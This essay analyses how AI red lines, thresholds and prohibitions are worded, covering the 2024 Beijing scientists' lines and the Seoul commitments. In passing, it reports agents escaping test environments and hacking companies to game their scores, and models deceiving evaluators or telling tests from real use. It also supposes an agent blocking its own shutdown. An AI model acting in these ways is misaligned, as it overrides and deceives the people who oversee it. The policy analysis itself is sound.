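# Drafting AI red lines so governments can adopt them

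## Red lines, thresholds and prohibitions: what the words mean and how government texts bind

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that its drafters say nobody may ever cross. Typical candidates are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, AI control over nuclear weapons, and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them accordingly). Scientists and campaigners have drafted lists of such limits, and governments have adopted some of them, usually after changing the wording. In an official text, a red line may appear as a threshold, a prohibited practice or a promise to manage a risk. Some of these forms create no obligations, and the others oblige different people to do different things.

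### One limit, three wordings

Take a limit on AI that copies itself without permission. A drafter could write it in at least three ways:

- Red line: "No AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance."
- Threshold: "If a model copies itself to another computer in any of 100 supervised trials, its developer must add safeguards before releasing it."
- Prohibition: "No company shall supply an AI system that can copy itself without its operator's approval. The regulator may fine a company that does so up to 5% of its yearly turnover."

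The red line closely follows a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the statement. The threshold and the prohibition are made-up examples.

The red line obliges nobody in particular to act. Its grammatical subject is an AI system, which no court can fine, and a developer, a cloud provider and a government could each conclude that someone else should act. The threshold names the developer and gives it a test with a pass mark, but only requires it to add safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer may release the model, even though the model could still copy itself if someone removed them.

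The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Crossing it brings the developer extra duties but does not keep the model off the market. Other thresholds trigger a report or a complete halt, so readers can learn very little from the word "threshold" alone.

The prohibition defines an act, an offender and a penalty, but it covers only supply. A company could build a self-copying system and run it inside its own laboratory without breaking the rule. The prohibition also doesn't apply outside the country that passed it.

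The confusion arises partly because specialists disagree on the terms. Schuett and colleagues treat a red line as one kind of threshold. In their scheme, a "capability threshold" combines what a model can do with the safeguards around it, while a red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They add that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted.

### The phrase in diplomacy

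The phrase "red line" was familiar in diplomacy long before anyone applied it to AI. Israel's foreign minister Yigal Allon used it in 1975 about a line that Washington had drawn for the Arab states. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, class red lines as coercive diplomacy, in which one state announces which conduct by another state may bring punishment. A red line can be deterrent, aiming to keep things as they are, or compellent, demanding a change, generally by a deadline. Turkey drew a compellent red line in 1998 when it demanded that Syria expel the Kurdish group PKK. Altman and Miller similarly describe red lines against the spread of nuclear weapons as limits on a country's nuclear capabilities beyond which it risks punishment.

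The best-known case is an American warning to Syria. On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about the Syrian government's chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that the red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would have "enormous consequences". Obama led a state with the means to punish, named a target and threatened a response, but he didn't specify how many weapons would count or what the consequences would be. DW's *Political 'red lines'* reported that governments often leave the consequences of crossing their red lines vague, and then face a dilemma because they would rather not impose heavy sanctions but must do so if someone crosses the line.

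A year later a chemical attack struck Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. Two weeks after the attack, at a press conference excerpted in Outlook India's *I Didn't Set A Red Line; The World Set A Red Line*, Obama argued that the international community's credibility was at stake, not his own. He had in mind the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. His argument recast a threat, which depends on the will of one government, as a prohibition that most governments had already accepted.

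The acts that states threaten to punish often differ from those that international law prohibits. Robinson and colleagues read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding only the actual production of nuclear weapons, so a red line against enriching uranium may forbid something the treaty allows. The threat itself can also be legally doubtful, since the UN Charter restricts threats of force.

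The basic difference between AI red lines and diplomatic ones is that the people who draft AI red lines can rarely punish anyone for crossing them. A group of scientists cannot impose sanctions or use military force, so its red line is closer to a proposal for a rule than to a threat. Crossing it has consequences only if a government imposes them. Diplomatic red lines are also directed at rival states, whereas AI red lines may apply to a company, a user or the software itself.

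### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

That last difference is the most useful way to divide AI red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the website of OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, separates unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. For example, a use red line forbids a person to direct an AI system to impersonate someone, while a behaviour red line requires that the system never claim to be human, whatever the user asks. The use rule can work with existing software, because the police can pursue the user. The behaviour rule requires the developer to build a system that complies even in the face of "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get round a model's safeguards.

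The post proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within behaviour red lines, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show an extremely low probability of failure before starting it up. It also acknowledges that developers probably cannot do this for many systems based on current language models, and treats that as a reason to build AI differently. A finance minister might instead vote against the requirement, since a strict burden of proof could keep a large part of a country's AI industry off the market. A ban on particular uses costs the industry far less, so governments would probably accept one sooner.

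Behaviour red lines are also harder to define, some much more so than others. *AI governance through global red lines* compares self-replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes, with "power-seeking", which does not. The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, which would arguably cover an AI agent installing a useful piece of software. It proposes setting two boundaries, one around clearly acceptable conduct and one around clearly unacceptable conduct, and then shrinking the grey area between them case by case. Self-replication also has a grey area. An AI agent that starts several more copies of the same model to share out a job has copied itself in one sense, but most drafters presumably do not mean to ban that.

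The wording of a red line also determines whether it limits what a system does or what it is able to do. "No AI system should copy itself" prohibits an action, while "No AI system should be able to copy itself" prohibits a capability, so a perfectly obedient model that could copy itself would break the second rule even if it never did so.

### How an international text binds

Governments can make legal or political commitments to each other. A treaty creates a legal obligation, which a state must perform in good faith even if its preferences change or its own laws conflict with it. A state harmed by a breach may claim reparation. If a state breaks a political commitment, the others can complain and apply pressure but have no legal claim. The governments' intent determines which kind of commitment a text creates, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Concept of Legalization*.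 States show that intent through the text's vocabulary and its form, such as whether they ratify it and register it with the United Nations.

Treaties and non-binding texts differ quite systematically in their wording. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, has published a table that pairs treaty words with their non-binding counterparts. In a non-binding text, "parties" become "participants", "obligations" become "commitments", "shall" becomes "will", and "enter into force" becomes "come into operation". British officials avoid the title "Agreement" for non-binding texts and often use "Memorandum of Understanding". Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties* describes such a memorandum as an informal record of an arrangement that is not legally binding.

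"Should" is weaker than any of these because it only recommends. Negotiators care a great deal about the difference. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, the United States objected to a sentence that said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts, and the final text uses "should".

But the word "shall" does not by itself show how strongly a text binds governments. Abbott and colleagues list binding treaties that contain very soft duties. Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, and parties to the covenant on economic and social rights must "take steps" towards realising them. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Conversely, UN conferences with no power to make law sometimes adopt declarations in firm,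 unconditional language.

All of these texts address states, because states traditionally made international law to govern their relations with one another. Porter notes in *Legalization* that some newer international rules apply directly to corporations, but international rules still usually reach companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model. Each party promises not to make the weapons and to forbid everyone on its territory to make them, with criminal penalties. A chemical company is therefore bound by its own government's statute. An AI treaty would probably work the same way, and it could fail to restrain companies if a state didn't join, joined but passed no law, or passed a law but hired no inspectors. A state's failure to join is a serious problem for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because a treaty without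 the United States and China would not cover the companies that build most of these models.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues describe how law-like an arrangement is along three dimensions, a finer measure than whether it is binding. Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. Precision is the degree to which it unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it. Each can vary independently, and Abbott and colleagues give examples of most combinations.

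| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition law | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

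European competition law started out vague but worked because courts and officials had the authority to make its rules more specific over the years. Similarly, "Do not drive recklessly" works because a judge decides afterwards what was reckless. Few such judges exist between states, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the actors a vague rule is meant to restrain are usually the ones who interpret it. The Beijing scientists also proposed that no AI system should "unduly" increase its own power. Without a court or an inspector, the developer would decide what "unduly" means.

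A precise rule can be weaker than a vague one. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual, a sign saying "drive slowly" will bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 won't slow them at all. A numerical AI threshold has the same weakness if it is set far above what current models can do.

An agreement's position on the three dimensions can change over time. The 1985 ozone convention was binding but mostly urged states to act rather than requiring specific steps, and the precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The openly aspirational Universal Declaration of Human Rights led to binding covenants. Supporters of soft AI declarations can fairly cite both, but they should also mention whaling, where the level of legalisation stayed about the same for decades.

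### Why negotiators leave things vague

Vague wording in treaties is generally "a deliberate choice", according to Abbott and colleagues. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements to precise and binding ones. Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The title of Klabbers's (2025) lecture course on treaty law, *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, describes the same practice. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, from 1967. Its English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, without "the" or "all" before "territories", so that each side could read it as it wished. The vague wording won a unanimous vote but postponed the dispute, and people still argue about the missing word.

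It is difficult to measure whether flexible wording leads states to do less later. Linos and Pegram (2016) point out in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* that states tend to save such wording for controversial provisions, so if they then do little, the controversy may be to blame and not the wording. Linos and Pegram avoided this problem by studying an agreement that states had had almost no opportunity to water down. Linos draws two lessons for negotiators. Firm standards can change what states do even in a non-binding text. Weak standards at best achieve nothing and at worst backfire, because governments put their effort into the firmly worded tasks and neglect the rest. Linos saw that risk in climate policy, where firm duties to cut emissions sit beside duties to plan for a warmer climate "as appropriate".

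Vague wording may not even win support. Kassab, in *Agree to Disagree*, found that vagueness makes countries less likely to ratify environmental agreements, and that countries that do ratify vague ones tend to have higher carbon dioxide emissions. The problem that Linos and Pegram describe may affect these results too, since negotiators are probably vaguest about what countries already dislike. Still, signing and ratifying are separate steps, and a parliament may see no point in approving a vague sentence that a minister was willing to sign at a summit.

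### What experts want from a threshold

Drafters of AI limits therefore face a choice between wording that is easy to sign and wording that someone can check. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues clearly favoured wording that can be checked. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and the University of Oxford, invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 responded. Most invitations went to OECD.AI's expert network and the rest to outside AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

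Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), which here meant frequently updated, enforceable by governments (1.46), justified (1.42) and harmonised between countries (1.14). There was less support for expressing thresholds in numbers (0.62). Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that bring in academia, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

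The respondents' views on consequences depended on the type of limit. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if its model crosses a red line (1.27). Support for a pause was weaker (0.83) if the model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot find adequate safeguards. Respondents were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against deployment for thresholds stated as a probability of harm, mainly because nobody can yet estimate those probabilities reliably. The experts therefore attached the heaviest duty to the limit they regarded as absolute, which may help explain why governments wary of that duty prefer the word "threshold".

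The survey has clear limits. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and the authors concede that it may have implied that they are. About 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Only about 115 people were still answering by the time they reached the questions about consequences. The averages also combine groups with different views, which matters for adoption. Respondents from outside the private sector averaged 1.33 on whether a company should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold, while those inside it averaged 0.5.

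### Measuring uptake

When a campaign claims that governments have "adopted" its red line, it may mean any of several things. Four levels of uptake help to keep them apart:

1. The word. An official text uses "red line", perhaps without listing any.
2. The substance. The text names the danger, such as AI that copies itself, but tells nobody to do anything about it.
3. A duty. The text obliges an identifiable state or company to act or refrain.
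4. An enforced duty. Somebody can check compliance and impose a consequence.

A statute that fines companies for supplying self-copying AI has the highest level of binding force even if it never uses the term "red line", while a summit declaration that lists many red lines may have the lowest.

To place a text on this scale, a reader can ask five questions:

1. Whom does it oblige?
2. What must they do, or not do?
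3. By what test can an outsider tell whether they have complied?
4. What happens if they have not?
5. What did the negotiators change between the proposal and the final text?

The first four need only the final document. The fifth needs earlier drafts or the original proposal, and it calls for some caution, because governments may have changed the wording to reach agreement or only to reflect a decision they had already made for other reasons. A ban may pass because no powerful industry wanted the banned thing, because the forum could act without unanimity, or because a scandal had just broken.

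## The five red lines of the 2024 Beijing scientists' dialogue

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which AI scientists from China and the West draft joint statements. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, started the series in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of five red lines.

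Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and two people from Chinese AI companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. As Concordia AI noted, the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company took on any duty.

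On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but mentions no promise. It also makes the statement sound firmer than it is. It says the scientists want to prohibit the development of AI systems that can do any of the listed things, but the text they signed does not use the word "prohibit", and on power seeking it limits only what a system does rather than what it can do. The Chinese title, which Concordia AI translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", does not mention red lines.

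### Five limits on AI systems

Like the line on self-copying, the other four lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) have an AI system as their subject and place no duty on anyone in particular. One signatory, Yi Zeng, has since put "Human Redlines" next to "AI Redlines" in his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. The slides include a rule against giving up human control, which only people could break.

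In a separate "roadmap", the scientists proposed measures to put the red lines into practice. Countries would keep national registers of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to use testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's rules against a global standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. The press release covers all this in one sentence about "a series of measures". A government that copied only the five lines would leave out most of what could make them work.

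The line on replication and improvement covers AI that can "copy or improve itself", including by building a new system at least as capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance". On a strict reading of "and", people must both approve and help, so an AI agent that trains its own successor unaided crosses the line even if its developer told it to. On a looser reading, a manager's approval is enough. Only the looser reading would let an AI company fully automate its own research. The scientists also didn't say whose approval counts, so approval from someone who stole the model might satisfy the line.

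*AI governance through global red lines* already counted self-replication among the unsafe behaviours that language models can pick up by imitating people. Self-improvement has since become the subject of a separate campaign. In September 2026, three civil society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Their request was close to what the Beijing scientists had written two and a half years earlier, which suggests that the earlier wording had not become a rule.

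### The trouble with power seeking

The Beijing scientists wrote that an AI system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This line limits conduct, so a system that could seize power but never tries to would comply. The scientists did not say what counts as power or how much is undue. *AI governance through global red lines* asks whether the line would cover a persuasive answer to a prompt, or an agent that gathers extra computing power to reach a harmless goal set by its user. Self-replication is easier to define because someone can check whether a copy exists.

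To apply the post's method of fixing clear cases on both sides and then narrowing the grey area, a regulator could start with two cases. An agent that spends the computing budget its user gave it is clearly acceptable, and an agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it to block its own shutdown is clearly unacceptable. Between them is an agent that rents extra servers on its user's credit card to finish a job on time. The regulator might rule that an agent may spend up to a limit the user has set and must ask before going over it. The next hard case would be an agent that talks its user into raising the limit.

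After enough rulings, the regulator would have a list of special cases, which the post offers as an alternative to a general definition. The list would look more like a code of practice on permissions than a ban on seeking power, which is probably appropriate. But the method needs someone with the authority to rule, as European competition law did. The post assigns this role to policymakers, regulators and experts.

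A real hard case arose in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents and concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. The agents gained unauthorised access, which increased what they could do. But if "actions to" refers to a system's purpose, they may have been seeking a better score rather than power.

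### Weapons, cyberattacks and deception

The weapons line covers AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that would "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". Citing the conventions saves the drafters from having to define biological and chemical weapons. However, the conventions bind states, and an AI system cannot violate a treaty because it cannot join one. The line cites no treaty on nuclear weapons. "Design" leaves out obtaining the materials and building the weapon, which may be harder. "Substantially" needs a baseline, because the same help could add little to what a government laboratory can already do but a great deal to what a student can do with a search engine.

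The scientists returned to the subject at their London meeting in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in full. In two years, they wrote, the best AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies found that the systems helped people write virology protocols substantially better than the internet alone did. By mid-2025 they could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Some models have crossed the red line if its word "substantially" means more help than the internet gives, but this evidence doesn't show that they have if it means enough help for a novice to finish a weapon.

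*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. The releases respect the Beijing line only if the safeguards work, since the line concerns the help that people actually get. The London statement calls current safeguards "far from adequate".

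The cyberattack line has the most obvious gap. It says that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but it gives no figure for a serious loss. A loss of $10 million could close a small hospital but would hardly affect a large bank. The line also gives no way to compare the harm from a power cut or a delayed surgery with a financial loss. Lawyers could also dispute whether an AI acts "autonomously" if a person picks the target and the AI does everything else.

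Only a very high figure would keep today's best models within this line. According to Tsinghua AIR's text of the London statement, AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The scientists expected attackers with minimal resources to gain some state-level capabilities within a year. OpenAI has since given two of its models its own "Critical" cyber rating (UK AI Security Institute, "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", December 2026).

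The deception line protects the tests for the other four red lines. It rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. This is hard to test because a perfect deceiver would pass. To get around this, one team can train a model to hide a known ability, and another team can look for it without being told what it is. However, this measures how good the testers are and is less informative about any model a company wants to sell. The wording also doesn't require intent, so a model might cross the line just by being very hard to understand.

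Recent evidence points to a real problem but doesn't prove that this red line has been breached. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish between tests and real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. At their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety and control efforts. But the wording of the red line includes "consistently", and nobody has settled how often that is.

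### Turning the cyberattack line into a rule

A government could not enact any of these sentences as written. The cyberattack line, for example, would first have to specify who must obey it. The obvious opening is "No company shall", because a regulator can find a company and fine it. That wording would not cover criminals who download and modify a model. It would also exempt governments' own hackers, and many governments would insist on that exemption.

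The drafter must then choose which act to forbid. Training a dangerous model is the earliest act a law could forbid, but a company doesn't know exactly what a model can do until after training. Release comes later and is easier for outsiders to see. However, a ban on release would not have stopped the 2026 attacks that Hiscott and colleagues describe, because those began inside the companies' own test environments.

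"Serious financial losses" cannot serve as the test, because the regulator needs an answer before anyone has lost money. The regulator could instead build a simulated company network and count how often the model takes it over without human help. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can settle much of this: which capabilities need testing, what evidence should come before deployment, and how outsiders can check without seeing trade secrets. But computer science cannot determine whether the limit should be one success in twenty attempts or some other number, so that remains a political question. The rule would also now limit test results rather than harm. A model could do badly on the regulator's network and still steal all of a bank's money, perhaps because its developer had trained it to do badly on the test.

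Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so the rule needs an exception for authorised research. The rule is then no longer a red line in the strict sense, because some people are allowed to cross it and the regulator has to decide who. Each licence also adds another place from which someone could steal the model.

The last step is a consequence. The regulator could order the company to withdraw the model, which works if the model runs on the company's servers. It does not work for an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and keep, so the regulator would have to test models before their release. A fine large enough to matter would also bring out the industry's lobbyists, who had little reason to fight a sentence about what AI systems should be able to do. The finished rule might read:

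> No company shall release an AI model that the regulator has not tested, or that takes over the regulator's test network without human help in more than one of twenty attempts. The regulator may license vetted security researchers to use such a model. If a company breaks this rule, the regulator shall order it to withdraw the model and may fine it up to 3% of its yearly turnover.

An outsider could tell whether a company had complied with this rule, which is impossible with the original. But the rule leaves out most of what the original covered. It applies only to releases by companies under the regulator's authority, and only to abilities that one test can measure.

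### Capability limits go out of date

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception all use the words "be able to", so they limit a system's capabilities. This is useful because the limits apply before anyone has been harmed, and with an open-weight model there may be no later chance to act. But a limit on a capability is easy to adopt only while no system has that capability.

If a government had enacted the cyberattack line in March 2024, probably no product on sale would have crossed it, so the law would have cost companies very little at first. In December 2026 the same law could ban models that companies already sell. The government would then have to order those models off the market, move the line, or accept the capability and control who can use it. This capability arrived in about two years, and treaty negotiations can easily take longer.

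The Beijing scientists saw the danger and called in their roadmap for ways to test the lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". Two years later, in London, they were still asking leading AI countries to build on existing work and develop their own capacity to test for cyberattack capabilities.

A limit on an AI system's conduct stays relevant longer than a limit on its capabilities. A rule against breaking into computers without permission, for example, makes sense however good AI becomes at doing it. But a conduct limit offers less protection against the first serious attack, and developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. A government could reasonably want both kinds of limit, with a date for revising the one on capabilities.

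### What the later dialogues changed

The scientists began to fix the wording within six months. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, they signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), whose recommendations Gardels printed in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The statement refers back to the Beijing lines but adds who must act, what they must do and who checks: developers of frontier AI "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the lines.

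The Venice statement adds "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. Early warnings partly solve the ageing problem, because they give a government some time to act before a model reaches the line. They do not make the lines clearer, and a developer still could not prove that its system will never "unduly" increase its power. The scientists acknowledged that they needed more consensus on the red lines.

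In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "global verifiable behavioral red lines", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* summarised it. "Behavioral" shifts the emphasis from what a system can do to what it does. "Verifiable" matches what the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues most wanted from a threshold. The scientists also asked developers for safety assurance and called for research into AI that is safe by design.

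The London statement of April 2026 does not use the term "red line". It asks governments and developers to agree on "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and to put them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary commitments. The delays need not be permanent. Verified defenders would get early access to the models to repair weaknesses, and developers would check the identity of other users. The scientists had said in Beijing that no AI system should have such cyber capabilities, but the London statement assumes that some systems will and proposes who should get access first.

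The London text would therefore impose a weaker duty in a stronger legal form. It also assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, which the Beijing lines do not. It keeps the themes of weapons and cyberattacks, but its priorities do not include self-replication, power seeking or deception, and it mentions loss of control only as a future danger. The agenda partly explains these differences, since Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a meeting about AI-enabled attacks. The move from forbidding a capability to delaying its release looks more like a response to the capability's arrival.

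### Who has taken up the lines

The documents that openly cite the Beijing statement mostly come from outside government. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign draws on it, and a World Economic Forum article (2025) mentions it while giving its own examples: unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems, and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. These examples do not include power seeking. "Breaking into computer systems" improves on the Beijing wording because someone can check whether it happened without adding up losses. The OECD.AI post also cites the scientists' dialogues, but with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the OECD's views.

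The most practical follow-up came from China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that gives developers red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception. According to Concordia AI, a companion report tested 18 leading models against them. The framework covers most of the Beijing list in terms a laboratory can measure. Power seeking again has no entry of its own, which is unsurprising given how hard it is to define. The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it.

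Governments have been much more cautious. On 21 March 2024, ten days after the Beijing meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI that the United States introduced and China co-sponsored. According to Concordia AI, its safety provisions covered matters such as testing, risk management and reporting misuse. The resolution shows what governments could agree on that month in a forum where the text had to suit nearly everyone. It was not a judgment on the scientists' proposal, because diplomats must have drafted most of it before the scientists met.

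Official Chinese statements contain some of the same ideas. The organisers' statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), refers to a "bottom line of security", human control and "behavioral boundaries" for AI agents. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI, includes President Xi Jinping on forestalling "loss of control". These phrases identify a danger but don't set a test or a penalty.

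The scientists may have influenced this language, since they met senior officials in 2024 and one signatory, the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan, advises on policy. In the same month, Xue argued publicly for international "bottom lines" on AI safety, modeled on civil aviation rules. But Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want AI under control and could have arrived at the same phrases without the scientists' influence. They also have a reason to avoid a stricter text, which would restrain Chinese companies while American ones might remain unrestrained.

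Supporters of red lines soon began to describe them differently. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, urged governments to agree on red lines, which he described as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". Risks vary in size, so a red line defined this way requires someone to decide how much risk is intolerable.

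## The 2024 Seoul commitments: thresholds that companies set for themselves

The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies pledged to set thresholds for severe risks from their frontier AI models. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union announced a plan to identify such thresholds too. Brian Tse had asked governments to agree on which risks the international community could not tolerate, but under the pledge each company would decide which risks from its own models were intolerable.

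### Two texts in two days

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out a political commitment by AI companies. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 Paris summit, explaining how it handles severe risks. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must also explain how the company chose the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

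The phrase "would be deemed" does not specify who decides. A later paragraph leaves the decision to the companies, which will continue developing and deploying a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. They take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The ministers promised less than the companies did. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds and "plan to collaborate" on them with companies, researchers and civil society. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, but that summit ended without any shared thresholds.

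| | Company pledge | Ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | Nobody yet; ministers plan to work on it with others |
| Who measures? | Each company, which should also consider outside tests "as appropriate" | Nobody in particular; ministers promote "credible external evaluations" |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed it? | Each company | Nobody |
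| What follows? | Safeguards or, "in the extreme", no development or deployment | Nothing specified |

News of the statement made it sound firmer than it was. The UK government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines on AI risk", but the term "red lines" appears in neither text.

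MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China sent representatives to the ministerial meetings but did not join the statement. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company pledge, two months after Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing scientists' statement.

### What became of the Beijing lines

The ministers named several of the dangers on the Beijing list. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This wording covers more acts than the scientists' word "design" but, unlike theirs, leaves out governments. Like the scientists, the ministers cited the two weapons conventions.

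The ministers also named models that evade human oversight through deception, or that replicate without "explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing scientists had also required human assistance, but the ministers left that out. Their examples of severe risks don't include power seeking or cyberattacks, although two years later cyberattacks became the first danger for which an OpenAI model reached the company's highest level.

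The ministers in Seoul adopted the substance of three Beijing red lines without creating a duty. They recognised that severe risks "could be posed", whereas the scientists had written that no AI system "should" do something. The overlap doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the ministers, because specialists in governments and companies were already discussing the same dangers.

The company pledge has clearer precedents. OpenAI (2023) published its first framework in December 2023, five months before the summit, and used risk levels to limit what it would develop and deploy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three company policies and finds the arrangement that the pledge describes: tests for dangerous capabilities, matching safeguards, and a halt if the safeguards are not good enough. Leading developers could therefore sign in Seoul without changing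 much about how they worked, while signatories that had no framework yet had more to do.

The forum also helped because it gave companies and ministers a date by which to announce something, without requiring the companies to agree on a single threshold or the ministers to pass a law. A common, enforceable limit would have needed agreement between rival companies and between governments with very different AI industries.

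### What "unless adequately mitigated" changes

A model crosses the Beijing line as soon as it can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Under the Seoul pledge, the developer may keep and sell such a model after adding safeguards, if it judges the remaining risk tolerable. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse harmful requests, blocking suspicious users and reserving the most dangerous functions for vetted customers. The Seoul limit therefore applies to the model and its safeguards together.

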